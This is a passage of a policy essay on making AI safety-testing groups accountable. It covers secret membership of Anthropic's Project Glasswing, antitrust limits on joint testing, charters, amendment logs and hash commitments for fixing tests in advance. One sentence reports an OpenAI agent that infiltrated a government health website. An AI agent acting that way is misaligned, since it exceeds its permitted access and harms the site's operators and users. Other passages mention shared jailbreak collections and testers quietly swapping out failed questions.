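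Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including itself. The others were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to "over 40" organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Fortune (2026) put their number at roughly 40. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use across the programme and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

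Outsiders know that IBM is a member because IBM announced it on 19 May. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them by sector, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and says that each must meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them and that the total came to about 200. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, including Australia, France, India and Japan. The Financial Times had learned of these 14 from an unnamed person.

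The totals are consistent. The 12 launch partners and about 40 others make up the "roughly 50" initial partners that Anthropic mentioned in June, and another 150 bring the total to 200. Only 13 of the names are public, or about one in fifteen. In early December, Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* still named the 12 launch partners but not the other 40 or so.

Secrecy makes sense for a hospital or a power company, but less so for a large software company, whose products are public and which already publishes their flaws. Anthropic could have named the large software companies and kept the more sensitive members secret. On launch day, it published hashes of many unrepaired flaws, which committed it to the details without revealing them. It could have done the same with the members' names and let a regulator or an auditor check the names against the hashes.

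Entry has since become more like an ordinary application process. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and said that Glasswing's members would move to the Specialized Access level. Anthropic could now publish how many teams applied for each level, how many it refused and why, without naming any team.

### What the 13 names made measurable

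Naming some members made it possible to study whether the programme worked. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of software vulnerabilities to compare the 13 named organisations with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models, so Mosk could be sure that none of the 267 were among the unnamed members.

The study counts the vulnerabilities that each firm disclosed in each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. It then fits this equation:

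log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's usual level + β × access + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities. The firm's level accounts for Microsoft always disclosing more than a router maker, and the month's level accounts for anything that affected all the firms at once. "Access" is 1 for a member from the month it joined and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the members' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did. This assumes that both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

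β came out at 0.784. This means that disclosures rose by a factor of about 2.2 relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 120 per cent. For an average member, which had disclosed 29 vulnerabilities a month, it amounts to about 36 more. With only 13 members the figure is imprecise, and a method designed for small groups gives a range of roughly 40 to 240 per cent. When Mosk pretended that the programme had started a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

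Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the members' own security teams found about 32 flaws per firm each month, up from 4. Vendors repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change significantly, but attacks are rare enough that the data can't rule out a moderate increase or decrease.

He also used the names to follow 7,237 outside researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software, often for a reward. He sorted them by whose code they had worked on, which he could not have done without knowing whose code the model was searching. Those who had worked only on the members' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the fall may continue a trend that had begun in 2025.

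The comparison with Chinese firms has weaknesses. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. The best-known Chinese firms in the sample disclosed about five vulnerabilities a month, compared with 29 for the members. Anthropic also chose some of the world's largest software companies as members, and they may have been about to adopt other AI tools. The study counts only disclosed flaws, but Anthropic reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks and hadn't yet disclosed most of them.

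Large firms outside China would be a more natural comparison, and Mosk has 26 of them, including Oracle, Intel and several security companies. But the 150 organisations that joined in June are not named, and any of the 26 could have been among them, so he has to stop this comparison in May, after two months. It gives an increase of about 40 per cent, which is only weakly significant. The shorter period, rather than the choice of Chinese firms, probably explains much of the difference between this figure and the larger one, because the gap with the Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months of access, at about 27 and then 68 per cent. The members' disclosures rose most from June onwards, when the comparison with firms outside China can no longer be used.

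The comparison is uncertain even in the two usable months, because some of the 26 may have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations that had access from April. If so, the study compares members with other members and underestimates the effect.

Oracle disclosed about 28 vulnerabilities per month before the launch, 67 per month in April and May, and 718 per month from June to September. If Oracle joined in June, this is strong evidence that access to the model matters. If it didn't, something other than access increased its disclosures about 25-fold, and the same cause could explain part of the members' increase. A register of members and their joining dates would show whether Oracle joined in June.

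Publishing all 200 names wouldn't have solved every problem. JPMorganChase disclosed no software flaws throughout the study, and a hospital or a water company may not disclose any either, so naming one would add little. Software vendors' names are the valuable ones. Anthropic could also give the full list in confidence to a researcher, who would rerun the comparison up to September and publish only the result.

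### When keeping a competitor out becomes illegal

A list of refusals also records competitors' decisions about whom to exclude, so competition law is relevant. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their good and bad effects, but condemn a few kinds outright, such as price-fixing and some boycotts. A company harmed by an illegal agreement can usually recover three times its losses.

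The case closest to a closed testing group is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1961. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and makers of gas appliances, tested appliances and awarded a seal of approval. Radiant Burners submitted its heater twice, and it failed both times. The company complained that the tests followed no objective standard, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the case, partly because the loss of one small manufacturer did the public no obvious harm. The Supreme Court revived it, holding that the alleged refusal to supply gas was the kind of boycott the law forbids even when the victim is small. There had been no trial, so the Court did not find that the tests were unfair.

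A failed test was so damaging because it led to the refusal of gas. If the example group only tells E that it doesn't qualify, E can still sell its model. If A, B, C and D agree with the big cloud companies that nobody will host a model without the group's approval, E is in Radiant Burners' position. A published criterion, and evidence that E failed it, would then help the group's own lawyers.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limited the rule. About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest ran a purchasing cooperative, which expelled one of them without notice, a stated reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that a court should condemn such an expulsion outright only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something that businesses need to compete. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal, so American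 law doesn't require an appeal body. A group with neither market power nor that kind of exclusive access can be quite unfair about its membership.

It is debatable whether Project Glasswing controls something important. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that an article on the competition-policy site ProMarket called the project a possible breach of Section 1 because members get exclusive access to the model. The obvious defence is that Anthropic picked the members itself, and a single company may generally choose its customers. The case for a breach would be stronger if the partners had a say in who else got in, since some of them, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security companies that aren't on the public list. Substitutes for the model existed but were weaker. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a government test of exploiting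 flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

European law puts more weight on procedure. Under its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, the European Commission will normally accept a joint standard if participation is open to all competitors in the affected market, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone has access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A group that doesn't meet all of these conditions isn't automatically breaking the law, but it has to show that its standard doesn't restrict competition. The guidelines also allow a small group to start the work alone to move quickly, as long as other competitors can take part at the main stages. The three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI could rely on this exception only if they let other competitors take part before the important decisions.

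### What members may do together

Testing together is usually less risky than excluding a competitor. Felstead lists four things that could cause trouble for AI developers that cooperate on safety: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information. A shared test needn't involve any of them, but an agreement to delay every model that fails it does restrict output, even if the reason is good.

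The agreement OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September 2026 looks cautious by this measure. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes it as a legally binding deal under which each company would test the other's commercial models through an API and promise not to keep the other's data. Each would see little more than a paying customer does, and neither would learn the other's release plans.

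Some existing cooperation has a more commercial purpose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about rivals that copy their models by collecting the models' answers. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. The companies present the copying as a security problem, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But copies also undercut them on price, and American officials estimate the cost at billions of dollars a year. A register of members' access should show separately who receives this information, because the reason for sharing it differs from the reason for sharing a warning about pathogens.

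American companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The antitrust agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. aicentral reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. One submission, from the International Center for Law and Economics, suggested protecting research partnerships with a market share of up to 25 per cent. This would help small developers that want to test together, but the largest developers would probably exceed the limit.

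### Names in return for lower liability

One American law already rewards cooperating companies for naming themselves. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the parties to a joint research venture can notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of their identities and plans within 90 days of signing their agreement. The government then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, its official journal. If someone later sues the parties over the activities in the notice and wins, they pay actual damages instead of triple damages. Courts also have to judge the venture by the rule of reason. To keep the limit on damages, the parties must report changes in membership, so the notices form a dated record of who joined and who left, on a website the group doesn't control.

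The list doesn't show refusals, fees or levels of access, and filing is voluntary. A group that operates as a standards body can also use a separate route, which Congress added in 2004. This route protects the organisation but not the companies taking part, and the notice has to name only the organisation. In return, the body's procedures must be open and balanced and include an appeals process. An outsider should therefore check which kind of notice a group has filed, because a research venture's notice identifies the members, while a standards body's notice mainly shows that somebody has promised fair procedures.

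At least one AI testing organisation has used the law. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, including some for safety, has filed since 2020 and reports members as they join and leave. Its membership is much broader than that of a club of frontier developers, but its filings suggest that an AI group can publish names in this form without too great a burden. Anyone can search the Federal Register to see whether another group has done the same.

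### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Some developers want more protection than this. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation existing law allows. In a September 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and asked for a narrow waiver that would let the leading laboratories coordinate on safety standards without fear of a lawsuit. The essay also urged them to slow the improvement of their models.

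FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. According to Fladgate, he was concerned that this might be "moat digging", a way for the few frontier companies to protect their position. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that Aidan Gomez, the Cohere head who had spoken of a "cartel", also thought stricter safety rules could help the leading laboratories stay ahead.

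Infocom reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google and said he thought no waiver was necessary. If three competitors can already do this legally, it is hard to see why they need an exemption. However, Felstead had argued the year before that companies may avoid useful cooperation just because a lawsuit is possible, even if they would win it.

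The disagreement is partly about what the companies would be doing. Running a common test and warning one another about flaws probably needs no exemption, and the Act on joint research already reduces the cost if that judgment is wrong. Agreeing to slow down may need one. Infocom notes warnings from lawyers that coordination between the big laboratories could count as restricting output. A notice in the Federal Register would not make an illegal restriction legal. Lehane is therefore most convincing about testing, and Amodei about pacing. Mark Zuckerberg, who rejects coordination, argues that developers have enough reason to move at a safe pace on their own.

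Ferguson and Gomez have a good point about motives, but a waiver needn't depend on trusting them. It could cover testing and the exchange of safety findings but not prices or customers, and it could expire after two or three years. Congress could also make the waiver conditional on a public register of refusals and the reasons for them, and on an independent appeal. If the group then admitted every developer that met its criteria, it would be hard to accuse it of keeping out competitors. If it kept turning away the same kind of competitor, the FTC would have the evidence in the register.

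## Publishing the rules and making them binding

Once outsiders know who belongs to a testing group, they need its charter, which contains the rules, to work out what each member must do. They can use the charter only if its wording lets them recognise a breach. Breaches also need to have consequences for members, or members probably won't take the charter seriously.

### What goes in the charter

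The example group's charter might settle the main questions like this:

| Question | Rule | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides admission? | Three outside directors, within 60 days, on the published criteria | Dates and criteria in the membership register |
| Which tests run, and when? | Each member enters its most capable model on sale in the first week of every quarter | Four results per member per year |
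| What result triggers what action? | A developer whose model gives fewer than 475 safe answers out of 500 repairs it and retakes the test within 60 days | Date and score of the second test |
| Who pays? | Members, in proportion to revenue | Each member's own statement of what it paid |
| How does the group handle conflicts of interest? | Nobody grades answers who has worked for a member, or owned its shares, in the past two years | Graders' names and careers |
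| How do the rules change? | Three of the four members and two of the three directors must agree, with 30 days' public notice | The record of amendments |
| What does a breach cost? | Suspension, and $5 million from the member's deposit | Dates in the register; a notice from whoever holds the deposit |

A pays 60 per cent of this group's budget, so it could rewrite the charter alone if votes were proportional to funding. The directors also have votes, in case all four members come to dislike the same rule.

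The two-year ban on graders who have worked for a developer might leave nobody to grade answers about pathogens, because few people can judge them and many of those people have worked for one. The group could instead publish each grader's past employers and bar her from grading those companies' models.

### A checkable rule and a vague one

Suppose the charter said only that members "will take appropriate action when a model performs poorly", and C's model gave 460 safe answers out of 500. Nobody could say whether that score counted as poor, and C could add a sentence to the model's documentation and call that appropriate action.

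Suppose the rule reads: "If a model gives fewer than 475 safe answers to the 500 questions, its developer will retake the test within 60 days. The group will publish both scores on the 90th day after the first test." C fell 15 short on 5 January, so it has until 6 March to retake the test. If both scores have not been published on 5 April, an outsider can tell, without reading any of the questions, that somebody has broken the rule.

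If the threshold were "95 per cent" instead of a count out of 500, C could pass by getting the group to strike out 30 of the questions it failed. A rule forbidding C to sell the model until it passed would be stronger than an agreement to publish a bad score, but it would carry far more antitrust risk.

Some vagueness is unavoidable because a model could pass all 500 questions and still do something alarming that nobody thought to ask about. The group may therefore want a general duty to act. It can make that duty easier to check by naming who decides and giving them, say, 14 days to publish the decision.

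### Recording every amendment

The group could see C's 460 in January, lower the threshold to 450 in February and replace the charter on its website. An outsider who visited in April would read that a model needs 450 safe answers and that C's gave 460. Everything on the website would be true, and C would appear to have passed. If C had openly broken the old rule, the outsider could have noticed by comparing the rule with the score. The silent change is the failure to watch for most closely because it removes that evidence.

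An amendment record prevents this by giving the old wording, the new wording, the reason, each member's vote, and the dates of the vote and the change. New rules should apply only to tests that start afterwards. The group can keep the record as an append-only log, where it can add entries but can't alter or remove them unnoticed. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. A group that runs its own log could still change an entry and recalculate every later hash, so outsiders should keep dated copies. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, keeps such copies of many sites.

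Such copies have already exposed a change. In January 2024 the news site The Intercept reported that OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. OpenAI's note about the update described the new policy as clearer but didn't mention the deletion. The company said it still banned using its tools to harm others or develop weapons, and wanted to allow some national-security work. That policy may be reasonable, but readers could only debate the change once somebody had compared the two versions.

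Rules can also change when new members sign. In July 2023, seven companies made safety pledges to the White House covering models more powerful than any then on the market. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that by September, when eight more companies joined, the pledges covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The new wording therefore also applied to companies that trailed the leaders. Anyone judging whether one of the first seven kept its pledges has to know which version applied to it.

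### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its March 2025 agreement on sharing information, according to the Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. The announcement lists the kinds of information members may share but doesn't include the agreement itself.

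In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Outsiders can compare the two posts and see that the scope hasn't changed. They can also check whether the Forum follows through on the update's plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum and to give more detail during 2026 on its work with prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses.

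Outsiders can't check the main claim, because the update doesn't give the number of warnings, how quickly members sent them or whether some members sent none. It describes a voluntary agreement that "enables" members to share, but outsiders would need the agreement's text to know whether sharing is required. An agreement that only permits sharing would let a member keep every flaw to itself, while one that requires sharing should include deadlines and exceptions.

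The Forum could publish the text without revealing any jailbreaks. It could also publish how many warnings were sent each quarter, the typical delay between discovery and warning, and how many members sent at least one. Because the Forum has so few members, the last figure might embarrass one of them, but it wouldn't help an attacker.

### The White House's unpublished testing framework

A government programme has left outsiders in much the same position. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order, quoted in Fortune (2026), says this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

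Most of the official account comes from one unnamed White House official, in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline and that talks with industry were under way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with invited companies and told them it would stay private.

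The order classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking abilities and the threshold at which the framework applies, but not the framework itself. The official said that just because things are unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This asserts a right to keep the text private but gives no reason to. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House didn't respond when the publication asked for one. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports a better argument from the White House, that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to hide the tests, but it hardly justifies hiding the terms on which a company takes part.

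People briefed on the meetings described some of those terms in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. The government would keep the models in high-security facilities and log who used them. Several officials would share the review, rather than one office running it. If these accounts are right, companies may read the rules and still not be able to tell whether they cover a model.

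Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. The first release ran to 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, as Marcus (2026) shows in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government says it can't separate out any part for release.

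The agency relied on three exemptions in the Act. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as drafts and legal advice. The claim to Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The claim to Exemption 5 is also questionable, because courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide rules that they already apply. A judge could settle both points by examining the seven pages in private, which would give outsiders a third-party check even if the text stayed secret.

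Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises large technology companies, objects that only the participants can see the framework. She says the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are good or find out which organisations helped shape the rules. The secrecy also creates a competitive problem. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. Semafor's sources worry that companies without a briefing won't volunteer for a review they know nothing about.

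Semafor's *Reed's view* suggests a more innocent explanation, that the government has no settled method to hide yet. This is plausible for the tests, since the science behind them is new, but it doesn't explain why the government can't publish seven pages on who takes part and on what terms.

### How a promise gains force

A member that only announces it will follow the charter risks just its reputation if it breaks the rules. Several measures can add to that risk.

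The members can sign the charter as a contract, which lets them sue each other. They probably won't, because a member would struggle to prove that another member's late report cost it money, and it may be late itself next year. Outsiders generally can't sue over a contract unless the parties meant it to benefit those outsiders. The group can therefore make an independent trustee a party to the contract, with the power to enforce it.

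Expulsion works if members need to belong, as American nuclear utilities did to be sure of keeping their insurance. But A knows that the example group would lose most of its budget by expelling it.

A deposit makes the loss more certain. Each member pays money to an escrow agent, such as a bank, which holds it under fixed instructions. If C's score hasn't appeared by the 90th day, the agent pays $5 million of C's money to independent researchers, and the other members don't get a vote. Whether this deters C depends on what C gains from a breach (G), what it forfeits (D) and the chance that somebody notices (p). C has a financial reason to comply only if

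p × D > G

A $5 million forfeit deters breaches worth up to $5 million if detection is certain, but only those worth less than $1.25 million if the chance of detection is one in four. Publishing the rules and deadlines therefore makes the penalty more effective without increasing it. But delaying an important model could cost C far more than $5 million, and American courts may refuse to enforce a forfeit that is out of proportion to the harm. Deposits are therefore better suited to late reports than to decisions about releasing a flagship model.

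Laws against deception can make a promise enforceable even if nobody signed it as a contract. If C tells customers that it follows the charter and doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission may treat this as a deceptive practice. The promise has to be specific enough to be false, so a company takes little legal risk by saying "we take safety seriously". A first case often ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys. Lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend vague pledges, because precise ones are easier to prove false.

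A statute can remove that incentive by requiring every developer above a certain size to publish precise rules and follow them. It also binds companies that would never have joined a group. But legislatures are slow, and a definition of a dangerous model can be out of date by the time it takes effect.

### The accord, the Paris call and two laws

The White House accord of September 2026 has the least force. The six companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor might review a company's procedures while an evaluator tests its models, so a company could keep this promise with only one of the two checks, though readers may expect both. The accord sets no penalty. A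 company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises might be liable for deception, but a federal agency under the administration that negotiated the accord would probably have to bring the case.

The Paris call of November 2026 is also voluntary, but one of its pledges is easier to check. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and gather them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies are missing from it, but not what a company left out as sensitive. Developers also promised to set up ways of interrupting their models, and the governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French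 president's office announced no timetable or penalties. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but aren't among the six governments that BetaKit lists as signatories.

California's SB 53, a statute in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per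 violation.

That sum is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company in this class, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter more than the fine. A bigger weakness is that each developer writes its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to breach. A testing group can still use the law to help enforce its own rules. If C's framework says that C will retake the group's test within 60 days of a failure, missing the deadline could violate Californian law as well as the charter.

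Australia's plan could go further, but it doesn't bind any company yet. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate for frontier developers operating in the country, alongside the results of a review into an OpenAI agent that had infiltrated a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the proposed law would require companies to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government hasn't published a bill or said which companies the law would cover, how quickly they would have to report incidents, how large the penalties would be or when the law would start.

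### What companies could show for their 2023 pledges

The best evidence on what AI companies do after making voluntary pledges comes from a study of the 2023 pledges. Wang and colleagues divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own wording, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They accepted only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and searched it by hand and with an AI search tool. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the pledges' vague wording.

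The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the pledge to secure model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The three indicators for this pledge were defences against hackers, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. No company showed evidence of all three.

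A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing about it. Only one of the eight pledges promised public reporting, and companies have good reason to withhold details of weight security. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests the others could disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights. Several of the 11 companies also develop few models, so the pledge may have suited them poorly.

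High scores can mislead as well. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, largely because companies that didn't make such models got full marks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and other companies averaged 41. Because the Forum requires applicants to publish safety guidelines before they join, this gap doesn't show that membership improves conduct. The study measures how much companies disclose, which isn't enough to show how safe they are.

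### Responsible Care and its limits as a comparison

The chemical industry offers evidence about conduct. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. At the end of the 1980s, the main American trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In its early years, the programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties for members that didn't follow the codes.

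*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001, correcting statistically for the kind of firm that chooses to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. This is probably because members benefited from the programme's good name whether or not they cleaned up.

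The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or roughly two thirds. An explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Self-regulation without penalties may therefore work when carelessness harms the member itself.

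AI models can cause both kinds of harm. A model that deletes a customer's files costs its developer money, so a group could probably persuade members to test for this without threatening penalties. If a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, most of the harm falls on other people, and the pollution results suggest the group will need penalties.

Two other differences favour a testing group. Responsible Care's codes mostly described how to manage a plant, so a firm could adopt the procedures without reducing its emissions, whereas a shared test measures what the model does. The example group also has four members instead of well over a hundred, which makes it harder for one of them to hide poor conduct. But AI models change much faster than chemical plants, and a developer that expects a large reward for being first has more to gain from cutting corners.

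The chemical researchers also had data that nobody has for AI. Since 1987, American law has required many industrial plants to report their toxic emissions to a public register, whether or not their owners belong to a trade association. The researchers could therefore compare the programme's members with non-members, and they found that the programme wasn't reducing pollution. A testing group can publish its own members' scores, but a similar comparison would require E and other developers outside the group to take the same test.

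## Fixing the tests in advance without revealing them

The group can promise in its charter to give every model the same test, but outsiders can't see the questions. If C's model gives 460 safe answers out of 500, the group could replace some of the questions the model failed and publish a better score, and nobody outside would know. To rule this out, the group has to fix the test before any model takes it, in a way that lets outsiders detect later changes without seeing the questions.

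### What to fix before the first run

Medical researchers often preregister their studies, which means publishing their hypotheses and methods before they collect any data. This matters because someone who has seen the results can usually find a reasonable-sounding choice of method that improves them. Suppose a model gives 460 safe answers, 20 unsafe ones and 20 blanks, and the example group's pass mark is 475 out of 500. The model scores 92 per cent and fails if blanks count as failures, but scores 96 per cent and passes if they count as safe. Both rules are defensible, so the group should choose one before it knows which members would benefit.

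*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that makes researchers settle this in advance and disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried beforehand, and on which models. Trying fifteen wordings affects how much a reader should trust the result, even when it isn't misconduct. A testing group has the same problem because it has to try out its questions. If it tries them on A's model and drops the ones that look too hard, A starts with an advantage.

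The group should therefore fix the questions, the expected answers, the grading instructions, the treatment of blanks, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the exact version of each model. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used a program that compared the version name the API returned with the registered one after every call, and stopped if they differed. This check catches an accidental update but not a dishonest developer, who controls the name the API returns. The group needs to hide only the questions and the expected answers, and can publish the rest in plain text.

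Saying in advance what a result would mean also helps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they preregistered this, in public or with a credible third party. If this rule is read literally, a developer that says it didn't preregister could still get full credit. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sets an earlier deadline, asking for a publicly verifiable plan made before the developers built the evaluation.

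Registering a test plan is most convincing when the results could not yet exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses researchers who try different models and settings until they get the answer they want. The team ran two tasks in 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered its full method on 25 March 2026. It reserved the main test for the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, and repeated it on five later ones. A testing group could get some of the same protection by fixing each test several months before it runs.

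### Hash commitments

A group that wants to hide its questions can post a hash commitment in a public registry instead of the questions themselves, like the codes that stand in for secret members in the register. A hash function turns any file into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

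The example group would use it like this:

1. It writes the questions and expected answers into a document and draws a long random number.
2. It joins the number to the document and runs both through SHA-256.
3. On 20 December, about two weeks before C takes the test, it publishes the code. It keeps the document and the number secret.
4. On the opening date it publishes both. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the code from December.

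This works because the commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the document from the code, and binding, meaning the group can't find a second document that gives the same code. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses commitments to track the data that goes into AI models, attributes hiding to the random number and binding to the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 code.

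The random number stops outsiders from guessing the result, as it does for the members' names. Suppose an auditor wants to fix C's result now and reveal it in 90 days, so she publishes the code for the word "fail". Anyone can calculate the codes for "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches. Publishing the code for the exact score is hardly better, because there are only 501 possible scores and a laptop can try them all in a fraction of a second. If she adds a 256-bit random number, a guesser also has to find the right one among roughly 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

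Binding can also fail if the group publishes only part of the code. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models should handle conflicting information, prints only the first 16 of each code's 64 characters. An ordinary computer can find two documents that share those 16 characters in an afternoon, because it takes about 2³² (four billion) attempts. Matching all 64 would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. A dishonest group could therefore prepare a hard test and an easy one with the same short code, then reveal whichever suited it. Nothing suggests that these researchers did this, but a group with more at stake should print all 64 characters.

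A code also proves nothing about timing unless somebody else can vouch for its date. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) discloses that its protocol was hashed before the evaluation but kept in the researchers' own repository, not deposited with an outside registry. The researchers also reported that no rule had met their strictest standard, which is to their credit. But people can rewrite the history of a repository they control, so readers have to take the date on trust.

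### One code for 500 questions

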